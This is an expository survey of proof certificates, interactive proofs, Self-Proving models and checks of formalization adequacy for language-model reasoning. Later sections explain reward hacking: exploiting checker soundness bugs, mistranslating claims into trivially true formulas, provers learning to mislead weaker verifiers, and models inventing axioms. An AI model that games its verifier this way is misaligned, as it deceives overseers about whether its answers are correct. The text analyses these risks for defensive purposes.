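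The conclusion about rank follows if the office is finite, but the formal premises don't include this, and first-order premises cannot express "finitely many" without naming a limit. Changing the logic to consider only finite situations would not help, because Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no sound system with checkable proofs is complete for entailment in finite structures. In practice, the user can add a premise that the office has at most 50 people, which first-order logic with equality can express, and the conclusion then follows.

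### How long propositional proofs must be

Propositional logic builds sentences from atoms with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and has no quantifiers. A situation assigns true or false to each atom, so n atoms allow 2ⁿ situations. A countermodel is a single situation, so it takes only n truth values to write down. A true entailment also always has a certificate, the list of all 2ⁿ situations, but with 90 atoms the list would be too long to store.

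Cook and Reckhow made the question of shorter certificates precise in 1979. They defined a propositional proof system as, in effect, a checker that runs in polynomial time in the length of its input and accepts some certificate for a formula exactly when the formula is true in every situation. The time limit rules out certificates that leave all the work to the checker. They showed that some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every such formula if and only if NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Most complexity theorists believe the two differ. If so, every proof system leaves some true claims without short certificates, although interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover, can still keep the checking short.

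For resolution, nobody has to rely on a conjecture. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole of their own if there are only n holes. With three pigeons and two holes, let p21 mean that pigeon 2 is in hole 1, and so on. A refutation starts from these nine clauses:

| | Clauses | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | {p11, p12}, {p21, p22}, {p31, p32} | each pigeon is in a hole |
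| 4–6 | {¬p11, ¬p21}, {¬p11, ¬p31}, {¬p21, ¬p31} | no two pigeons share hole 1 |
| 7–9 | {¬p12, ¬p22}, {¬p12, ¬p32}, {¬p22, ¬p32} | no two pigeons share hole 2 |

Ten resolution steps are enough to derive the empty clause. As n grows, the number of clauses in the problem grows like n³, but Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially. In 1987 Buss found proofs of polynomial size in Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems with a few axiom schemes and rules. His proofs work by counting, which is possible because a line in a Frege proof can be any formula, including one that expresses how many pigeons the first k holes contain. A line in a resolution refutation can only be a clause.

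Natural deduction can simulate Frege systems with polynomial growth, so Fitch-style proofs of the pigeonhole principle can be short too. It can also simulate resolution with polynomial growth, so on length alone the Fitch format is the safer choice: its proofs need never be much longer than resolution proofs and are sometimes exponentially shorter. Dana's proof takes about a dozen lines either way, but the choice could matter for a claim that a staff rota cannot work because there are more shifts than people. A prover would still have to find the short proof, and most automatic provers for propositional logic search for something close to a resolution proof.

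### Certificates from SAT solvers

SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a set of propositional clauses can all be true together. Engineers use them to check hardware and software, and they produce the largest certificates. If the clauses are satisfiable, the solver returns an assignment that anyone can check. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that an answer of "unsatisfiable" leaves the user with nothing to inspect, and that in a security analysis this answer may mean no attack exists.

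SAT solvers write a certificate, usually in the DRAT format, which lists the clauses that the solver added and deleted. To test an added clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false. It then looks for a clause whose literals are all false except one, concludes that the remaining literal must be true, and repeats this until every literal in some clause is false. This contradiction shows that the added clause follows from the earlier ones. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) reports that finding the next usable clause is the most time-consuming part of checking, and that a single added clause may require thousands of these inferences.

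Their LRAT format removes the search by adding hints, which list the clauses to use and their order. The pigeonhole problem above has an LRAT certificate of two lines:

| Line | New clause | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | {¬p11} | 4, 2, 5, 3, 9 |
| 11 | { } | 10, 1, 7, 2, 8, 3, 6 |

For line 10, the checker assumes that pigeon 1 is in hole 1. By clause 4, pigeon 2 is not in hole 1, so by clause 2 it is in hole 2. By clauses 5 and 3, pigeon 3 is also in hole 2, which makes clause 9 false. For line 11, the checker starts from the result that pigeon 1 is not in hole 1 and reaches a contradiction in the same way. Line 10 covers four of the ten resolution steps, and line 11 covers the other six.

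A checker that only follows hints is simple enough to verify. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built verified checkers in the proof assistants Coq and ACL2. In their tool chain, a fast unverified program converts the solver's DRAT output into LRAT, and the verified checker tests the result against the original formula. An error in the unverified program can leave the user without a certificate, but it cannot make the verified checker accept a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. Newer solvers can skip the conversion. For *Happy Ending* (2024), Heule and Scheucher had the solver CaDiCaL send LRAT directly to a verified checker while it was still solving.

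Formally verifying a checker no longer has to make it slow. On 65 certificates of between 10 MB and 4.6 GB, Philipp found that his verified LRAT checker was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one processor thread and took 38% as long on eight. He ran the tests on one laptop that was also doing other work, so the figures are rough. His checker's guarantee also relies on an ordinary compiler, whereas the guarantee for cake_lpr, a slower verified checker, extends to its machine code.

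DRAT and LRAT are stronger than resolution because they also permit clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable. Preserving satisfiability is enough for a refutation, as with Skolemization. A solver can therefore introduce a new atom as an abbreviation for "a and b". Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, note that this gives DRAT the same power as extended resolution, which is resolution with such definitions. Cook showed in 1976 that extended resolution has polynomial-size refutations of the pigeonhole principle. Each step of the proof defines a new arrangement without the last pigeon and the last hole. If some other pigeon is in the last hole, it moves to wherever the last pigeon was. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons and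 one hole.

A solver benefits from such definitions only if it finds them. The refutations in Szeider (2026), *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, contain only clauses that follow from earlier ones, so Haken's bound applies to them. The problem with ten pigeons and nine holes takes 415 clauses in the encoding above, and its certificate was 63.4 MB. But the fastest verified checker in the comparison checked it in 0.16 seconds.

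### The Pythagorean triples proof

Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver to settle an open problem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive integers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7824 can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7825 cannot. Anyone can check the division for 7824 in about a second. The impossibility proof for 7825 starts from 18,944 clauses and takes up almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format.

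They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about 35,000 processor hours. Compression reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to distribute, so they published a 68-gigabyte file that describes the case splits. A recipient can use this file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check the proof in about 16,000.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* describes a second run, in which a verified checker confirmed the proof. That 2016 paper reports that the proof took up 175 terabytes before hints were added and 389 terabytes after, in GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT. Solving took 508 processor days, adding the hints took 871, and certified checking took 2,608. The checker used at most 67 MB of memory. The result still depends on the clauses encoding the problem correctly. Heule and colleagues produced them with 19 lines of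 C that a person can read.

A published certificate may not stay available. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the 68-gigabyte file was dead. Szeider's own tool checks certificates inside Lean as they arrive from the solver and does not store them. It checked 25.9 terabytes of certificates this way to establish a result about colorings of the numbers from 1 to 312. It also processed 174 terabytes for a theorem about hexagons, but Szeider does not claim that theorem because the version used for that run recorded its results in axioms that contradict one another. Streaming the certificates avoids storing them, but anyone who wants to check the result with a different program has to solve the whole problem again.

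### Short certificates and detailed ones

The 68-gigabyte file is small because the recipient has to redo the solving. A certificate can instead leave out only routine computation. Barendregt and Barendsen's Poincaré principle is that a proof should omit computational steps, such as those that show 2 + 2 = 4, and let the checker recompute them. Chihani and colleagues warn that the trusted base then has to include an implementation of a programming language, with its compiler and memory management.

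One existing Lean command turns each line of an LRAT certificate into part of a proof term, but it ran out of memory on the 63.4 MB pigeonhole certificate. Szeider's tool instead runs a verified checker as compiled code and records in an axiom that the checker accepted the certificate. This keeps the theorem small, but makes it depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Miller and his colleagues' foundational proof certificates let the supplier decide how much of a proof to leave out. They come in several formats, all read by one kernel. Some proof steps need no guidance, because they can never make a provable goal unprovable. Others involve a choice, such as which individual to use in proving that someone is a partner on leave. At each choice, the kernel calls a small lookup program, which is part of the certificate format, to find the answer in the certificate. If the answer is missing,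 the program can allow every possibility and leave the kernel to search. Chihani and colleagues explain that the certificate may then be smaller, but the kernel has to reconstruct the missing information. A badly written lookup program may cause a check to fail or run forever, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

Blanco, Chihani and Miller, in *Translating between implicit and explicit versions of proof*, use the same kernel to fill in a certificate's missing details, a process they call elaboration. The kernel checks the supplier's certificate alongside a blank one in a format that records everything. The two must agree on every choice, so whatever the kernel finds by searching is recorded in the blank certificate. A separate program of about 200 lines then checks the completed certificate without any search or unification. The user has to trust this program and the code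 that reads and prints formulas, but not the kernel.

They tried this on about 950 resolution refutations from the automatic prover Prover9. Adding the substitutions made the certificates 16% larger on average. Recording every detail made them 2.8 times as large on average, ranging from 1.02 to 6.54 times. The small checker took less than a hundredth of a second on each. At these sizes, there is little reason to accept a certificate with gaps from a language model, since the supplier can fill the gaps before sending it.

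The reverse process, distillation, discards details. It can help when a proof contains very large terms that unification can recover, or when a reader wants only an outline, such as the list of lemmas. Both processes keep the underlying argument. Blanco and colleagues note that pairing almost always fails to turn a proof without lemmas into a resolution refutation, which uses each derived clause as a lemma. Pairing also cannot shorten a pigeonhole refutation by introducing the counting argument that Buss used, because that requires a prover to find a different proof.

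## Guarantees that hold against any prover, and models trained to meet them

Nobody can prevent a language model from attaching a bad proof to a false claim, but a user can run a verifier that rejects such proofs regardless of who wrote them. This guarantee is a property of the verifier, so it holds against every possible prover, including a dishonest one that has the verifier's source code and unlimited computing power. It does not make a model useful, because a model that wrote only gibberish would also never get a false claim accepted. Usefulness depends on how often the model's true answers come with a proof that the verifier accepts, which someone has to measure separately for each model.

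### Interactive proofs

The certificates described so far are finished documents that a checker reads. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, a more general arrangement in which the verifier can ask the prover questions, choose them at random and tolerate a small probability of error.

Suppose a prover claims that two firms' charts of who works with whom have different structures, meaning that no matching of one firm's employees to the other's turns the first chart into the second. With 50 employees in each firm, there are far too many matchings to try. Instead, the verifier secretly flips a coin to choose a chart, replaces the names with randomly assigned numbers, and asks the prover which firm's chart it is. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the numbered chart is equally likely to have come from either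 firm, so any prover answers correctly with probability 1/2.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, require two properties of a verifier. Completeness means that some honest prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim. Soundness means that the verifier accepts any false claim with probability at most s, the soundness error, no matter which prover it faces. The verifier should also need less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the work itself. In the chart example, s is 1/2. A formal proof read by a bug-free checker is an interactive proof with a single message and s = 0.

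To reduce the error, the verifier repeats the round with a new coin flip and accepts only if every answer is right. A prover with a false claim has to guess correctly each time, so the error after T rounds is (1/2)ᵀ, which is less than one in a million for T = 20. The coin flips have to stay secret until the prover has answered, because a prover that knew them could answer every question correctly even if the charts had the same structure.

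Repetition helps less when a single round rarely exposes an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organizer who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If the schedule violates one of its J requirements, each check finds the violation with probability 1/J. With J = 100, the organizer needs 459 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 1%, whereas checking each of the 100 requirements once is certain to find it. If the verifier is a person who makes mistakes, more checks also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. A true claim that passes each check with probability 0.98 passes 20 independent checks only about two-thirds of the time.

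Interactive proofs probably cover more claims than short certificates do. Shamir proved in 1992 that, if the verifier runs in polynomial time and the prover has unlimited computing power, they exist for exactly the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory. These include whether a propositional entailment holds, even if it has no short certificate. They exclude first-order entailment because it is undecidable, but include whether a claim has a proof of at most n symbols.

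### Self-Proving Models

Amit and colleagues call a model Self-Proving if it answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. They measure this by the model's verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a random question from a stated distribution.

| Property | Belongs to | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | verifier | every question |
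| Soundness | verifier | every question, answer and prover |
| Verifiability | model | questions from the stated distribution, on average |

A model with verifiability β is correct with probability at least β − s, where the soundness error s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Acceptance is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if s is small compared with β. If s is 1% and the verifier accepts only 2% of a model's answers, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong. If s is 0, every accepted answer is correct, even if the verifier accepts very few.

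The first of two training methods, Transcript Learning, uses records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted the proof. The model learns to predict the prover's part of each record, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Amit and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this produces a Self-Proving model from a number of examples that grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages. One assumption is that the function the training maximizes is concave, which means it has no local peaks below its maximum. This is generally false for neural networks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method works for actual language models.

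If an efficient program for the honest prover exists, it can supply the records. Otherwise, a generator can sometimes construct the proof before the question. For example, a proof that a large number p is prime may use the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find from p. The generator can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns specific to the generator rather than a general skill.

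The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), needs no records of successful proofs:

```
repeat:
    draw a question at random
    let the model write an answer and its replies to the verifier
    if the verifier accepts:
        make each token that the model wrote more likely
```

Amit and colleagues prove that the average update is in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. Rejected attempts don't change the model, so it must already succeed sometimes for this training to work. The researchers suggest using Transcript Learning to reach that point first.

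### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

They tested both methods on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The prover sends the answer 53 with two coefficients, 1 and −1, and the verifier checks three equations:

- 53 = 1·212 − 1·159
- 212 = 4·53
- 159 = 3·53

The last two equations show that 53 divides both numbers. The first equation shows that any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

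No prover can get the verifier to accept a positive number other than 53, the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The false answer 51 fails because it does not divide 212. The number 1 divides both, but the prover would also need integers a and b with 212a + 159b = 1, which is impossible because the left side is always a multiple of 53. The soundness error is therefore zero. The verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, while the usual method of finding the answer may take many more steps.

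Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They then tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
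| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. A user who relies on the verifier has to discard these answers along with the wrong ones. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training records nearly eliminated these unproven correct answers. The resulting models also proved answers that took more steps to calculate than the records contained, so they had not merely learned to copy out the calculation.

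RLVF was slow, taking four million iterations and more than a month on one machine, compared with 100,000 iterations for Transcript Learning. The RLVF run began from a weaker model than the one in the second row. The paper gives this starting model's verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another. Each model learned just one task with one verifier, and Amit and colleagues leave to future work a general model that can satisfy many verifiers.

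### Restricting the model to valid steps

A program can prevent a model from writing invalid steps, rather than rejecting them afterward. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool for this called LogicGuide. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of candidates. When the model opens a special block marked for an inference, LogicGuide uses Peano, a theorem-proving environment, to find which conclusions follow in one step from what is already established. It then blocks every token that would not lead to one of those conclusions. In the Dana example, such a tool would let the model write that Dana is a partner but not that she is on leave.

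The model first has to formalize the premises in similar blocks. LogicGuide ensures that these formulas are grammatical, but it cannot ensure that they mean the same as the English. It also does not restrict the prose that the model writes between blocks. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam is a sheep, then wrote that this contradicted Sam being a snake and stopped, although nothing in the puzzle prevented Sam from being both.

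Poesia and colleagues tested LogicGuide with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B, which much stronger models have since replaced. With it, the two GPT models solved nearly all the puzzles in PrOntoQA, an artificial set of problems about whether a statement follows from given rules. On ProofWriter, a similar set, their accuracy rose from chance to about 80%. On 60 new problems about permissions and duties, GPT-3 improved from 61.6% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66.7% to 78.3%. LLaMA 13B did worse on ProofWriter with LogicGuide than without it because it often gave the same relation different names in different formulas.

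Formalization errors usually left the models unable to reach any conclusion. A model formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of the solutions, mostly because it had left out a "not". When no further inferences were available, the models declined to answer in 78% of cases. Without LogicGuide, only GPT-3.5 Turbo ever declined, and it did so in 9% of its predictions. These rates come from short puzzles with simple sentences, and Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language is often ambiguous and hard to formalize.

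They also used the tool to select training data. An existing method, STaR, trains a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. This works poorly on true-or-false questions, where a model that reasons badly still gets the right answer about half the time. LLaMA 13B did not improve meaningfully on PrOntoQA when trained on its unguided solutions. Training on all its guided solutions with correct answers raised its accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, and training only on solutions with a completed formal derivation raised it to as much as 86%.

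As with an LCF kernel, someone who receives only the finished text has to either trust the program that ran or use a checker on the formal steps.

### Checking a sketch

In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) propose letting the model write only an outline of the proof. For each part, the model states a goal, names a method such as case split, induction or contradiction, and lists the facts it uses. It can leave gaps, but must state exactly which formula belongs in each. For Dana, the outline might be a proof by contradiction with a gap for "Dana is a partner".

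A kernel expands the outline into smaller claims by fixed rules. For example, a case split on whether Dana signed would produce two claims, one assuming that she did and one assuming that she did not. The kernel proves each claim itself or sends it to an external solver, whose answer counts only if a trusted checker accepts the certificate that comes with it. If a claim fails, the kernel reports where and why, and the model revises that part of the outline. The kernel accepts the theorem only when no gaps remain, so a bad outline can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted if the trusted base is correct. Kommuru and colleagues include in that base the code that translates claims for the solvers, which they call a common source of subtle errors.

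The design follows established practice, but the evidence that it improves results is weak. The paper reports higher pass rates than earlier systems on three benchmarks, including 92.21% on competition problems. However, it doesn't name the language model, give the number of attempts or provide code, so nobody can reproduce the figures from it or tell how much of the improvement comes from the outlines rather than the model. Poesia and colleagues, by contrast, compared the same models with and without their tool.

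### Proofs about the model itself

It is sometimes possible to prove that a small enough network never gives a certain kind of wrong answer. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports such proofs for small trained components that answer yes-or-no questions about relations between people. None of the 23 components that learned the task ever answers yes when the right answer is no, whatever the size of the input. Lean has checked the proofs for nine of them. All the proofs assume that the component receives the right input, and the paper can only measure how accurately a language model extracts that input from text. A proof that a model never wrongly answers yes would make a separate certificate for each "yes" unnecessary, but nobody has a comparable result for a whole large language model.

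### When the verifier is also a model

A fixed verifier needs an exact specification of what counts as correct, which many tasks lack. Researchers have therefore tried to train the verifier too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes games in which one network learns to convince another, which learns when to believe it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extend these games to several rounds of questions. They prove that if a problem has a valid proof system, its valid systems correspond to the approximate equilibria of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then plays its best response.

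Such an equilibrium is hard to find because the verifier has to withstand the worst possible prover on the worst possible input. Ordinary training only reduces the verifier's average error on the examples and provers used in training, so a stronger prover could still find an argument that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on programming problems, each with a correct solution and another into which a model had inserted a subtle bug. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, had to decide whether a program met its English specification. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. When they replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true labels during training, the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate. They warn that the strong theoretical results behind interactive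 proofs do not carry over to such systems, and that readers should not treat the method as a guarantee of safety.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used existing models without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier then accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, for up to twelve turns in most of the tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The verifier accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the remaining answers.

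The results were worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. With weaker pairs of models, the answers the verifier accepted were sometimes no more accurate than the others, or even less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues write that the verdict "degrades to near-chance" when the verifier lacks subject knowledge. In the ideal case, a false claim survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ, where q is the largest probability that it survives one round. For a verifier that doesn't know the subject, q may be close to 1. A verifier that misses a flaw once is also likely to miss it again, so extra rounds may add little.

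Zhang and colleagues, using the same runs, conclude that the value of a verifier's acceptance varied with the task and the pair of models. In two additional tests, they told the prover to defend a wrong answer. The verifiers rejected most of these answers, but this result covers only those particular provers. Their theory applies to a verifier model only if its chance of passing a false claim has been bounded for every prover strategy. They prove that, given such a bound for each round, the overall guarantee holds even if the prover adapts its answers and the rounds are not independent. A proof checker has such a bound when its kernel is correct, but no one has established one for a language model acting as verifier.

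### Doubly-efficient proofs

The classical theory permits a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is faster still. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such proofs to computations that consult an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the verifier cannot inspect. The oracle could be a human expert or the web, and the verifier should rarely need to consult it.

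Debate, an earlier proposal for this problem, has two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. Their method needs only one model, which may be dishonest. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that the method cannot work for every computation. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

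Chen and colleagues therefore assume one of two conditions. The first is robustness: the result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If that fraction is 1%, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result. A random spot check then finds a false answer with probability of at least 1%, and 459 checks bring the chance of missing every false answer below 1%, as in the schedule example. The number of checks does not grow with the size of the computation. The full protocol needs further steps, because the prover could choose its false answers after seeing which ones the verifier will check. The prover has to send checksums of its answers in advance and prove that it asked the oracle the right questions.

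The alternative condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The values of such a polynomial at different points constrain one another so tightly that the verifier needs only one query. This protocol is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues give some protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power and a faster one that is not.

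Deductive arguments are rarely robust. If an expert has to confirm each of Dana's four premises, one wrong answer can change the result. The same is true of a long contract in which every passage has to be right, an example Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work. They suggest making computations robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. For a contract with n passages, though, a prover could still reverse the verdict on one passage by changing only about one in 2n of the answers. The number of checks would therefore still grow with the length of the contract. The paper proves its results as theorems and doesn't test them on a language model.

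### What training on a verdict rewards

Amit and colleagues describe RLVR, a widely used method of training language models on automatically checked answers, as an implementation of RLVF. In the RLVF procedure above, the update depends only on whether the verifier accepted, and doesn't use the correct answer. This is harmless if the verifier is sound, because the probability that it accepts a wrong answer is then at most the soundness error. But if the verifier has a soundness bug, text that exploits the bug earns the same reward as a valid proof.

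Exploits can even earn more reward than valid proofs. Suppose a model can find valid proofs for 60% of its training problems, and a certain string makes the checker accept any claim. A model that always writes the string gets full reward on every problem, including those whose claims are false. Once the model has produced the string by chance, training will tend to make it more common, even if nothing in the model represents it as cheating. The RLVF run on common divisors lasted for four million batches of 2,048 attempts each. At that batch size, a string that turns up once in a million attempts will appear about once every 490 batches.

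Verifiability measured with the faulty checker would rise throughout training, so this measure could not reveal the problem. The risk is real, because proof checkers in use have had soundness bugs. One precaution is to recheck accepted proofs with a second, independently written checker that is not used in training.

Selecting training examples by certificate, as Poesia and colleagues did, creates the same incentive, because an exploit that passes the check enters the training data. Plain Transcript Learning is safer if a trusted program writes the records, since the model then imitates valid proofs. When the verifier is itself a language model, even an unsound argument earns the reward if it persuades the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that their games train a powerful prover to at least partly mislead a weaker verifier, and that this skill could also work on people.

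Even a perfect checker does not remove the incentive to mistranslate a claim if the model also writes the formal statement. The model could translate "Dana is not on leave" as L(d) → L(d), which is always true, and earn the reward with a one-line proof that any correct checker would accept.

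## Experiments on whether the formal statement matches the English claim

A model can mistranslate a claim even when nothing rewards it for doing so. Suppose that the first premise of the Dana example changes from "every" to "only":

| English | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Every auditor who signed the report is a partner | ∀x((A(x) ∧ S(x)) → P(x)) |
| Only auditors who signed the report are partners | ∀x(P(x) → (A(x) ∧ S(x))) |

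The new premise allows an auditor to sign without being a partner, so it no longer follows that Dana is not on leave. In one countermodel, Rosa and Dana are both auditors who signed the report. Rosa is the only partner and is at work, while Dana is on leave.

Now suppose the model translates the new premise with the old formula. Every formula in the certificate is the same as before, so a checker still accepts the Fitch-style proof and the resolution refutation. A second, independently written checker accepts them too, because neither program reads the English. If the model had used the right formula, the checker would have rejected line 5 of the Fitch-style proof, because it would no longer follow from line 1.

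A formalization is adequate if it means the same thing as the English claim. Many papers call an adequate formalization "faithful", but the word has a different meaning in "faithful reasoning".

### Letting a solver derive the answer

In Logic-LM and LINC, two systems from 2023, a language model translates the premises and the question into a formal language, and a solver works out what follows. The model therefore can't make an invalid inference, such as concluding that Dana is a partner because all partners signed. But it still chooses the predicates, decides which premises to include and writes every formula. Clark and Katz (2026) point out in *FOL-Proof* that this design moves the potential for error to the translation rather than eliminating it.

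An early attempt checked the model's translation against a second one. In *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro translate PrOntoQA puzzles, and wrote a small grammar that turns the puzzles' restricted English into first-order logic. An automatic prover tests whether the grammar's formulas entail each of the model's formulas. If a formula fails, the program tries changes such as reversing an implication or adding a "not", and keeps a change that passes. In the example above, it would reject (A(x) ∧ S(x)) → P(x) and accept the reversed formula. McGinness and Baumgartner report that the method significantly reduced errors of meaning.

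The test works in only one direction, so a formula that is too weak also passes. For example, L(d) → L(d) passes because it follows from anything. The grammar also covers only the sentences that occur in these puzzles, and it could have translated those without a language model.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested in Lean whether models distort a formal statement to make the proof easier. This was rare when a model wrote the statement and the proof together, even under conditions designed to provoke it. Models still made errors when they wrote the statement and the proof in separate stages. GPT-5 invented axioms in the proof stage, which can be detected by comparing the two stages' output. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and language models acting as judges did not detect this. A user can guard against invented axioms by not allowing the premises to change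 after the first stage, but this does not correct premises that were mistranslated.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Some sentences have several adequate formalizations that are not equivalent. Clark and Katz give the example "Every student read a book":

| Reading | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Each student read some book, perhaps a different one each | ∀y(Student(y) → ∃x(Book(x) ∧ Read(y,x))) |
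| There is one book that every student read | ∃x(Book(x) ∧ ∀y(Student(y) → Read(y,x))) |

If three students each read a different book and nothing else, the first formula is true and the second is false. The second formula entails the first, because if every student read the same book, then every student read a book.

Suppose a language model claims that, because every student read a book, any two students have read a book in common. This has a short proof from the second formula, but it doesn't follow from the first, since the three students are a countermodel. The second formula is an acceptable translation of the sentence, but a certificate based on it is useless to a user who meant the first.

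This kind of ambiguity is common. Clark and Katz write that up to 48% of the sentences in audited collections have several legitimate readings, citing *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026). The June version of that paper gives somewhat different figures. Brunello and colleagues counted a sentence as ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent formulas were defensible once the meanings of the predicates were fixed. They found ambiguity in 51 of 100 sentences from MALLS, a collection that GPT-4 generated, and in 49 of 275 entries from FOLIO, a standard test set in which an entry is either a single sentence or a story of about six. The two reviewers, both trained in logic, at first disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries.

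The audit also found that the reference formulas used to score models were wrong in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. The creators of MALLS had said that people checked these test sentences. Errors in the references make models look worse than they are. When Brunello and colleagues scored Gemma 4 31B against corrected formulas, its accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. On the unambiguous entries alone, it reached 82.7% and 93.9%. These tests supplied the predicates and their meanings, which a model usually has to choose for itself.

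### Checking a translation against a grammar

FOL-Proof, the system that Clark and Katz built, allows for ambiguity by comparing the model's formula with every reading it can derive from the sentence. No language model takes part in the verdict. The system works in four steps:

1. It checks that the model's formula is well formed.
2. It parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand. Another program then lists the possible orders of "every", "a", "not" and similar words.
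3. A fixed set of rules, the adapter, turns each result into a first-order formula. It skips constructions that the rules do not cover.
4. After matching predicate names such as "saw" and "see", the solver Z3 looks for a situation in which the model's formula and the derived formula differ in truth value. If there is none, the two are equivalent.

The system certifies the model's formula if it is equivalent to at least one reading of the sentence. It rejects the formula if it has searched all the readings that the adapter supports and none matches. It abstains if the search was incomplete, if the grammar or adapter could not handle the sentence, or if Z3 ran out of time. Malformed formulas get a separate verdict.

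For the mistranslated premise about partners, Z3 would find a situation like the one in which Dana is an auditor who signed but is not a partner. FOL-Proof might abstain before reaching that step, though, even if the English sentence is easy to understand. Its default rules exclude unrestricted relative clauses such as "who signed the report", and some versions of the adapter don't handle the word "only".

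Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on three existing sets of reasoning puzzles, ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA. They also built LongFaithCheck, which has 2,000 longer sentences, each paired with a formula. Half of the formulas are correct, and the other half each contain one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication or a missing "not". FOL-Proof certified all 1,000 correct formulas and rejected all 1,000 wrong ones. On ProofWriter, it certified 77.8% of the correct reference formulas and abstained on the rest.

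They then used FOL-Proof as a filter for translations by three small language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. A separate program derived the answer to a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and all its premises. Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions that the system answered:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answered | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Best single model, unfiltered: answered | Best single model, unfiltered: selective accuracy |
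|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 20,058 | 25.5% | 74.5% | 100% | 46.7% | 87.2% |
| RuleTaker | 19,021 | 70.2% | 29.8% | 100% | 70.5% | 88.9% |
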